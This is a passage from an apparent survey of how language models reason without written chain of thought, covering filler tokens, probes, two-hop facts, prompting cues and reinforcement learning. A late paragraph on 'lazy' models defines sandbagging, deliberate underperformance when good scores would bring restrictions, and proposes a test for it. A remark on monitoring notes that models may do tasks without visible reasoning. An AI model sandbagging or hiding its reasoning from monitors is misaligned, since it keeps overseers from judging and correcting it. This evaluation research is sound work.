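Filler can change a score by disrupting the format of the reply. On multiplication, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of problems with ten examples and no filler. With animal or fruit names as filler, it produced very long outputs instead of short answers and scored zero, so the score no longer measured whether it could multiply. Without examples, it scored zero with or without filler. Ten examples that gave only the answers are unlikely to have taught it multiplication, so they probably showed it how to present the answer.

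Extra tokens can also affect the answer through attention, which divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens so far. Adding 100 tokens changes how much weight every other token receives and moves the answer further from the question. To see whether Qwen3-235B was using filler to work on the problem, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from receiving any information from the text before them. On multiplication without examples, counting still raised the score to 60.7%, compared with 60.9% when nothing was blocked. The model could not have used the blocked tokens to work on the question, so the gain of about three points must have come from something else, such as a shift in attention or position.

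Other experiments on the same model suggest that filler sometimes does carry information about the problem. When the task was counting variables, animal names as filler helped Qwen3-235B considerably and Fibonacci numbers only a little. Using a technique called activation patching, Baherwani and colleagues ran the network with Fibonacci filler but replaced the internal values at the filler tokens in a single layer with those from a run with animal names. Patching at any layer they tried up to layer 30 closed more than 90% of the gap between the two kinds of filler. At layer 50 it closed about half, and from layer 70 of 94 it did not help. Success at the first layer is unsurprising, because replacing the values there is almost the same as replacing the words. The failure at later layers suggests that the network had already extracted the useful information from the filler by then.

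They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal values. A probe given the values averaged over the animal names could pick the right number of variables up to 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It reached at most 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 57% with no filler. Information about the answer had therefore built up in the values at the animal names, although a probe can find information that the network never uses.

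### What the network has computed before it writes

Probes can also test how much of the answer a model has worked out when it starts a chain of thought. If it had already worked out the whole answer, the written steps would add little. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's internal values at each point in the reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks.

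In the parity task, the model had to tell whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. After Qwen3-32B had written its count for the last digit in the list, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.94. One digit earlier, the probability was 0.51, about chance. The trained model showed the same jump. Parity is an extreme case, because someone who has counted all but one digit still knows nothing about the answer. The probe could therefore stay near chance until the last digit even if the model was doing useful partial work. But the result is evidence against the idea that the model had finished the calculation in advance and was only writing it up. On another task, which asks whether a path connects two points, the answer also became predictable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

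On easier questions, such as common-knowledge ones, the probes detected signs of the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore had the model skip reasoning when the probe's confidence was high. Qwen3-32B then answered 16.2% of the common-knowledge questions and 12.4% of the MMLU questions without reasoning, but none of the parity problems. Its average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

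On almost every task, however, the early signs were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning. The probes may have missed some of what the network had computed. The comparison also used Qwen3-32B's non-thinking mode, in which a smaller model from the same family often writes out its working. But if the difference is real, a model that expects to reason does not first compute everything it would have computed for an immediate answer. A direct-answer score would then measure what the network does when it must answer at once, which it does not always do before reasoning.

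### Several scores without reasoning

Without writing any steps, Claude Opus 4.5 solves either 46% or 60% of the same kind of arithmetic problems, depending on how many times the prompt repeats the problem. Qwen3.5-397B's scores on multiplication range from zero to 99.3%. Baherwani and colleagues obtained the higher score when they gave the model ten examples and used it through a commercial service instead of running it themselves. None of these figures is clearly the right measure of either model's ability without reasoning.

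One could take the highest score. Repeats and filler contain no hint of the answer, so a model that needs them to solve a problem is still solving it without written steps. Every direct-answer score is then a lower bound, which rises whenever someone finds a better prompt. The objection is that extra tokens also allow extra computation, so the model may be doing a larger calculation when it scores 60% than when it scores 46%. On that view both scores are correct, each for its own amount of computation. The objection is weaker where the gain comes from attention or format, as with Qwen's counting filler, because there the plain prompt was partly interfering with a calculation that the network could already do.

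Opus 4.5 gained 14 points on arithmetic when the problem was repeated. Repetition adds no layers, so on either view a shortage of layers does not explain the failures it fixed. A low score with one prompt is therefore not enough to show that a forward pass lacks the ability. Before concluding that a task requires written reasoning, a tester should try repeats, several kinds of filler and different numbers of examples. This matters most for monitoring, where a plain prompt could make a task seem to require visible reasoning when the model can do it without any.

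## Two-step factual questions: known facts that are not combined

A model may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his wife was Yoko Ono, yet give the wrong answer when it must immediately name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two lookups, and they call the middle item, John Lennon, the bridge entity. The question involves no calculation, and a modern network is deep enough for far more than two steps, so the limits on long sums and long lists cannot explain the failure.

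### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues measured this failure in OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures the gap as the share of joint questions a model gets wrong, counting only those where it gets both single facts right.

Suppose a model answers 20 joint questions, and a tester also asks it for each of the facts separately:

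| | Joint question right | Joint question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both single facts right | 7 | 5 |
| At least one single fact wrong | 1 | 7 |

The gap is 5 out of 12, or 42%. The seven failures in the bottom row don't count, because missing knowledge is enough to explain them. The one success in that row suggests a guess or a memorised answer. Dividing by all 20 questions would give 25%, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers define the denominator the same way.

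The measure treats one right answer as proof that the model knows a fact. *Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that the model may not recall the same fact reliably when it is part of a longer question. If a model recalls each fact 90% of the time, it will recall both only 81% of the time, so a 19% gap will appear even if it combines facts perfectly. The paper therefore first checks that the model's knowledge of the single facts is stable. Failures remain after this check, and allowing a chain of thought corrects 70% to 75% of them.

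Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap was smaller in larger models on four tasks, including naming the capital of the country a park is in. It fell from 72% for Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the version with 405 billion, though the 70-billion version did as well as the largest. Reasoning models also had smaller gaps, with 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Exact-match marking may exaggerate some of these gaps. One task asks for the opposite of an English word in Spanish, and a model gets no credit for giving the Spanish for a different but reasonable opposite.

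### Facts taught separately

Questions about the real world can also make a model look better than it is. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly answer the United States just because her name and the country's often appear together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose first item and answer may have appeared together in training text. But training sets are so large that no filter is likely to catch every case.

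Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They generated 693 sets of a person, a spouse and the spouse's city of birth, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about them, each in 30 paraphrases. For 450 sets, the training data contained the single facts and the joint question of where the person's spouse was born, answered both directly and with a chain of thought, so the models could practise combining facts. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts, in separate documents. The test asked the joint question about those 243.

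The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the joint questions when they could write a chain of thought, but their direct answers to these questions were no better than chance. The two open models gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question. The answer format is unlikely to be the cause, because the models had practised direct answers on 450 sets and the software restricted the open models to valid answers.

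Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. Separating the two facts with facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and with ten it fell to chance. Without fine-tuning, the model also did better than chance when the prompt contained both facts mixed with facts about ten other couples. Success after training on both facts in one document need not involve two lookups, because the model can learn to associate "Russ" with "Showing" directly, without going through Hay.

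In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked it who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without reasoning step by step, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both. That is roughly a third of the rate expected if it always combined the facts it could recall. But no text had linked the fictional people to the answers, so the model must have combined the facts in at least some cases.

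### A second lookup that comes too late

The leading explanation is based on the order of the layers. To answer the question about "Imagine" directly, the network must first find Lennon and then use that result to find Ono. Suppose the link from Lennon to Ono is in layer 10, but the network doesn't identify Lennon until layer 15. The second lookup then fails, even though the network contains both facts. If the model first writes "John Lennon", it starts again from the bottom layer with the name already available, so it can use the link in layer 10.

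Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence in six open models with between 6.9 and 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could still answer after they deleted part of the wording. A model that answered "Yoko Ono" when asked for "the spouse of Imagine", for instance, didn't need the first lookup. They then copied the network's internal values at one word and one layer into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe what they represent. If the output described John Lennon, the values already contained the bridge entity.

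When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, at the word "Imagine" or its equivalent. The answer appeared around layer 17, at the last word of the question. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared around layer 12 when the model failed and around layer 9 when it answered correctly. The explanation predicts such a delay, but it was small in most models, and in two of the six the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

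Biran and colleagues also took internal values from a later layer, put them back into an earlier one and let the pass continue from there. Depending on the model and the word they chose, this could correct between 32% and 66% of the failures without new information or training. This is good evidence that the network often contained the information needed to answer. But they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a network with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

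### Why the order of layers is not enough

Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread randomly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order. If order were the only problem, accuracy would be near 50%, but their models were at chance. They also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into the lower 12 layers and the second facts into the next 12, and direct answers remained close to chance.

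They suggest that the network represents the bridge entity in two different ways. "Hay" is an output when the model learns who Russ married and an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal values that make the network produce the name may not be the ones that let it look up a fact about the person, but writing the name turns it into an input.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found this kind of mismatch in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. The training data contained every individual fact, but its two-step questions used only 95% of them. The network eventually answered new two-step questions if the second fact had been part of some two-step question in training, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the network stayed near chance. When a fact appears only on its own,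 the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to output it and never learn to look up that fact from an intermediate result.

This account fits the results of Balesni and colleagues better than layer order does. Their models could combine an invented first fact with a real second one, which had probably appeared in many contexts in ordinary text, but failed when the second fact was also invented. The account also explains why moving the second facts to higher layers didn't help, since the training still presented "Hay" as a written name.

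Zhang and colleagues largely fixed the failure by running the same four layers twice, which forces the network to use one format for inputs and intermediate results. Accuracy rose to 97% on questions where only the first fact had appeared in earlier two-step questions, and to 84% where neither fact had. The same design reached 79% and 66% on questions in ordinary language.

Making a network bigger does not reliably have this effect. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 to 774 million parameters. Each recalled 93% or 94% of single facts but answered only 1% of the joint questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50% on a simple two-step question about birth years, where guessing gives 33%. Most of that advantage over guessing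 disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

Other evidence suggests that networks do not always work through the facts in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found the expected order on two-step questions. But on four-step questions, the final answer became readable around layer 4 of Llama 3 8B, and the first bridge entity only around layer 6. They propose that the network recalls many related facts at once and that later layers select among them. If so, a failure could come from recalling the right fact too weakly instead of too late. They tested only two models, neither larger than 8 billion parameters.

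A model can also answer correctly without showing any sign of the middle step. When Khandelwal and Pavlick asked Llama 3 3B for the birth year of a film's director, they found no readable trace of the director in the cases the model got right. Their method may have missed it, or the model may have learned to go straight from the film to the year.

### Recent models on two, three and four steps

Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), built a test from real facts that people rarely mention together. One question is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most likely answer would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which a model can treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, leaving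 it only one fact to look up.

The models had to answer immediately. These are the scores, in per cent, with a plain prompt and with filler that counted to 300:

| Model | Two steps, plain | Two steps, filler | Three steps, plain | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 scored only 9.7% on two-step questions and 3.9% on three-step questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Gemini's scores are less certain because Greenblatt couldn't switch its reasoning off. He counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

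Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-step questions when it could reason first, so almost none of its failures came from facts it didn't know.

Greenblatt also tested questions whose facts a model can recall in parallel. With the problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 correctly added two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, 85.7% of the time. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such facts, it scored 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%, with filler in both cases. The models could recall and add two facts, but often couldn't use the sum to look up a third.

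In a further test, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 the facts in the prompt, with tables for every step, such as one listing Nobel Prize winners by year. With repeats, the model answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. The task amounts to matching text, which may need fewer layers than recalling a fact. Even so, the model could do three dependent lookups in one pass when it didn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights.

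GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 questions and put each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, with no reasoning tokens in any reply. One question concerns the inventor whose name Belgrade's airport bears. The model must count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions describe Belgrade through the Danube, then the Danube through the city of Ulm, and finally Ulm as Einstein's birthplace:

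| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

From a small, informal test, Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess that part without working out the city, but Astra's falling scores suggest that it depended on the earlier steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports much better results on chains of lookups than earlier models achieved.

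Subramani suggests that Astra's looped design (also described in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, much as the repeated layers did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. He reports that OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. The two models being compared differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right, but the small-scale experiments make Subramani's plausible.

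### Knowledge, skill or route

A model that lacked one of the facts could not answer the combined question however long it reasoned, so the claim that it can answer would be false. Missing knowledge explains very few of the failures in Greenblatt's test or in Balesni and colleagues' first experiment. It may explain more failures elsewhere, because the measure counts a fact as known after a single right answer.

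A model that couldn't combine facts would fail even with the steps written out or the facts in front of it. Opus 4.5 succeeds in both conditions. Low scores when a model like this answers directly don't show that it fails to understand how two facts fit together. The skill may still be missing in some cases, since a quarter or more of the failures in *Composition Collapse* remained with a chain of thought.

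The best explanation for most of these failures is that the network contains both facts but can't use the result of the first lookup to start the second within one pass. Its ability to do this also depends on how it learned the second fact, so adding layers is not the only remedy, and the network can combine some facts but not others. When Greenblatt restricted the two-step questions to better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%. A claim that a model can answer two-step questions directly is therefore reliable only for the kinds of fact the tester used.

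If the model can write out steps, the claim about its ability can be much broader, and it may need to write only the name of the bridge entity. The narrower inability reading is right about many individual questions, because the model as trained can't answer them in a single forward pass. The configuration reading is right that telling the model to answer immediately keeps it from writing the few words that would have been enough. Like the direct-answer prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, these tests don't settle whether the default reading is right.

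## "Let's think step by step": reasoning that models did not use by default

Testing the default reading requires a prompt that lets a model reason without helping it solve the problem. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) came close in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by starting the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". Unlike the worked examples for BIG-Bench Hard, this sentence was the same for every task and didn't show how to solve any of them.

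### One sentence at the start of the answer

The researchers ran the model twice on each question. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continued the text freely. The second prompt added that continuation and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model finished with a number a program could mark. For comparison, they put an answer phrase straight after the question.

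Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems with several steps. On GSM8K, it raised the same model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% and the largest PaLM model's score from 12.5% to 43.0%. Scores did not consistently improve on two sets of problems that don't need several steps, and accuracy on one set of common-sense questions fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

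The comparison has the same weakness as the direct-answer prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, because the answer phrase encourages the model to answer without reasoning. The wording of that phrase could also lower a score for causes unrelated to reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% with one answer phrase and 54.3% with another, and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared with the second phrase. On MultiArith, reasoning still raised the score after the same change, from 22.7% to 79.3%.

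Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other phrases in place of their sentence, which makes a better control. These are some of the MultiArith scores, in per cent:

| Phrase at the start of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
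| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

The remark about the restaurant gave the model as much room to reason as "Let's think step by step" but didn't encourage it to, and the model did no better than with the plain answer phrase. This is what the default reading predicts, though the control isn't perfect, because an odd remark may change the subject of the text that follows. The result for "First," is also informative because, although the word isn't an instruction to reason, text that begins with it usually goes on to list steps.

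When told to think step by step, the model sometimes only rephrased the question instead of reasoning. Other times it reached the right answer, kept going and changed it to a wrong one. Small models gained little from the prompt, as with worked examples.

### Reasoning behind a less likely first word

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, removed the encouraging phrase as well. They gave the model only the question and changed only how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding, the usual method in such tests, takes the most likely token at each step. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most likely first tokens, started a separate answer with each and continued all ten greedily. They kept the answer with the highest model confidence.

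They measured confidence only on the tokens of the final answer. At each token's position, they subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely, then averaged the differences. Suppose the answer is 64 and each digit is one token. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.40 and the second most likely token 0.36, then gives "4" 0.90 and the second most likely token 0.04, the differences are 0.04 and 0.86 and the confidence is 0.45.

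In one GSM8K problem, a glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that, and Kylar wants 16. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 cost $64. Google's PaLM 2 Large produced these answers, among others:

| Rank of first token | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | Kylar needs to pay $60 for 16 glasses. | 0.058 |
| 8 | If Kylar buys 16 glasses, he will pay $60. | 0.032 |
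| 10 | Calculates 16 × 5 = 80, takes off 40% of the price of 8 glasses, which is 16, and gets $64. | 0.994 |

Greedy decoding gives the first answer, 60, and so would a majority vote. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence instead gives the only one in the table that shows any working. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the highest-confidence answer of the ten contained a chain of thought.

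The method picks a branch by the model's confidence, which is calculated entirely from the model's own probabilities, so it works on questions whose answers nobody knows. Picking the branch by looking up the correct answer would have proved much less, since one of ten guesses may be right by luck. The method raised PaLM 2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, and that of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 9.9% to 25.1%.

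The search still contributes to the result by producing ten answers instead of one, forcing first tokens the model would seldom choose, and leaving the final choice to an outside procedure. Ten attempts alone don't explain the gain, since sampling ten answers in the ordinary way and taking the most common brought PaLM 2 Large only to 40.6%. Most of those samples began with a direct answer. But 63.2% is the score of the model combined with the search, and the model on its own would have answered $60 to the question about Kylar. "Let's think step by step" scored higher than the search with PaLM 2 Large, at 75.1%, but lower with Mistral-7B, at 17.5%.

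The hidden chains were also mostly short. Wang and Zhou found correct ones for problems that took one or two steps, but the model began to struggle at three. On a task that asked whether a coin was still heads up, the method raised accuracy from 70% to 94% after two possible flips but only from 48% to 55% after four. In multi-step arithmetic, the model tended to calculate from left to right instead of following the order of operations. The idea that models could reason but did not do so by default explains their failures on easy problems much better than their failures on hard ones.

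### Two fixed tokens and a chicken

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced the search for each question with a search for one short opening per model that would improve its answers to every problem. They used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions or reason. They took 20 likely openings from each model and, for each opening, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems. They then chose the opening whose answers agreed most with one another, again without using the correct answers.

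For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the best opening was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". These two tokens raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42% to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%.

The model had up to 31,744 tokens with or without the "Okay" opening, so a lack of room cannot explain the difference. Its replies were already long without the opening, averaging 4,800 tokens, compared with 6,700 with it. Some other openings led to replies twice as long as "Okay" did, but to lower accuracy than no opening. "Okay" evidently changed what kind of text the model wrote. At the start of the first or second paragraph, it raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but at the start of the third, fourth, fifth or sixth,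 it lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

The effect probably comes from the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in the later part of Olmo's original training. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated this part of the training. Answers that started with "Chicken" then scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. In a similar test, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". With the instruction "Think duck duck goose", the model then scored 17%, slightly above the 15% with "Think step by step".

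Kojima and colleagues' sentence may therefore have worked largely because similar words preceded worked solutions in the training text, rather than because the model understood an instruction. The evidence is suggestive, since the scores in the "duck duck goose" test were low and came from a different model. "Okay" kept its effect after the edit, so the model had probably also learned the association earlier.

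These results depend on the model. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried. The Olmo base model they tested could reason all along, but partly because its developers had included many reasoning examples in its training data.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning or triggers it

If opening a response with two tokens can match reinforcement learning, the training may mainly teach a model to produce those tokens. In Olmo, training raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one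 attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. But pass@k is a generous measure, since a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128. One success is enough to refute the claim that the solution is beyond the model, but few people would say the model can solve the problem in the everyday sense.

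In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasoning skills from the timing of their use. They sorted the sentences that a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 kinds, which can include checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a direction in which to push the base model's internal values so that it would write that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two predicted different next tokens, the software used the reasoning model's internal values to determine which kind of step was due and pushed the base model in the matching direction.

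Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, this method recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model while pushing the base model at only 5% to 12% of tokens. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. Pushing in random directions made the base models worse. In four models that learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, the method recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones, but they acknowledge that their method may have missed some of what imitation changed.

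But knowing when to do something can be a large part of a skill. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an opening word helps on harder problems. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%, about a third of that gain. Accuracy reached 18.4% when the researchers also used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Using the base model's most likely token at such positions gave only 14.7%, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not produce the full benefit either. On these problems, the base model needed repeated guidance at points that only the trained model could identify.

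There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no solutions could be in the training data. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each test problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning had no effect, because it works by strengthening successful attempts and so needs some to start with. The researchers then rewarded programs for each test case they passed, and later only for passing them all. For about 450 training steps after that change, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its score rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all of them. A nudge to reason step by step would not have helped before this training, so the original model's failure is well explained as a lack of ability.

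The two sets of results are compatible. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve in 128 attempts only if its earlier training had included a little of the task and the practice problems were just beyond its existing ability. Earlier training usually covers school and competition mathematics well. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all of them at least once.

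Training may also have both effects, one after the other. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on reinforcement learning for a model with a trillion parameters, reports that the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose early and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. It describes the early gains as patterns dormant since the original training, but a rise in pass@1024 can't show whether the patterns were dormant or new.

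### Models that set their own reasoning length

Developers have since made reasoning the normal behaviour, as the default reading would suggest. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could switch thinking on or off, and developers could set a token budget for it. *Steering thinking*, also from Anthropic, explains that current Claude models decide whether to think and how much, within the user's effort setting.

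Whether a model thinks without being asked still depends on the software's defaults, as with GPT-5.1. Anthropic turns thinking on by default in Claude 5 and later models, but developers have to turn it on in their requests to Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8.

When models set their own reasoning length, they tend to write disproportionately long chains for simple problems and reason too little on complex ones, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Reasoning too little on complex problems lowers accuracy more. *DyCon* (2026) found that skipping the thinking stage did little harm on GSM8K but much more on hard problems.

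*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) looked for both over-reasoning and under-reasoning in AI agents working on MATH-500 and on GAIA, a set of tasks that often require tools. The cases it classed as under-reasoning consistently had wrong or incomplete solutions, while over-reasoning mostly used extra time and tokens. The link between too little reasoning and failure is plausible but hard to interpret, because a judge who sees an incomplete solution is likely to conclude that the agent reasoned too little. A stronger test would be to make the agent continue and check whether it then succeeds.

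Length is also a poor measure of whether a model has reasoned enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study of "underthinking", in which models abandon promising lines of reasoning too early. In that study, wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than right ones, and models switched to a new line of thought 418% more often in them.

### What "lazy" could mean

People may call a model lazy when it could have worked out an answer but didn't. The word can refer to a trained habit of answering briefly, a misjudgement of how hard the problem is, or deliberate underperformance. A different change in the test would affect each of these.

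A model that answers briefly out of habit does so because similar questions in its training data had short answers. Its behaviour should therefore depend on the form of the prompt and the first few words of the reply, and a neutral opening should be enough to change it. The experiments with "First,", "Okay" and "Chicken" show this pattern. The decisive evidence comes from editing the training data, where moving the association to another word made that word trigger the reasoning.

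Wang and Zhou suggest instead that models trained mostly on simple questions come to treat hard ones as simple too. If so, a model should reason for longer on problems it rates as harder, and its careless failures should be on problems it rated as easy. A tester could check this by asking the model beforehand how likely it is to answer correctly without working through the problem. The tester could then tell it truthfully that most models get the problem wrong, which should make it reason for longer if misjudgement is the cause. If the model had already rated the problem as hard and still answered at once, habit is the better explanation.

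The glasses problem is some evidence against the idea that the model misjudged the difficulty. PaLM 2 Large answered $60.00 with a confidence of only 0.029, so its probabilities reflected great uncertainty when it answered. But that uncertainty is measurable only once the answer has begun, and the model may not have had a usable estimate of difficulty when it picked its first token.

A model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, if it can produce the right answer but withholds it because of what a good score would lead to. Neither a low score nor a short chain of thought can establish this, since a model could reason at length and still give a wrong answer on purpose. A score that changes with the stated consequences would be better evidence. A tester could keep the problem, the settings and the room to reason the same, and tell the model in one condition that high scores will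 lead to restrictions on its use and in another that they will not. If accuracy fell only in the first condition, and the model's written reasoning or internal activations contained the right answer before it gave a wrong one, sandbagging would be the best explanation. Kojima and colleagues' results give no reason to suspect sandbagging, because their prompts mentioned no consequences and even the neutral word "First," raised the score.

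## Answer formats and effort settings: when the instructions cause the failure

A model that would reason by default can fail because of its user's instructions. Programs that call a language model often need the reply in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each part of the reply in a named field that other software can read. Many users also choose an effort setting. Either choice can prevent reasoning that a task needs. Asking a model to reason also lowers its score on some tasks.

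### The dispute over JSON

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared ordinary text with JSON and two similar formats. In one condition, the prompt asked for JSON with a field for the reasoning and a field for the answer. A stricter condition used JSON mode, a setting that makes the model's output valid JSON. The tasks included GSM8K and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several names. These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

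| Model | GSM8K, text | GSM8K, JSON requested | GSM8K, JSON mode | Last Letter, text | Last Letter, JSON requested | Last Letter, JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

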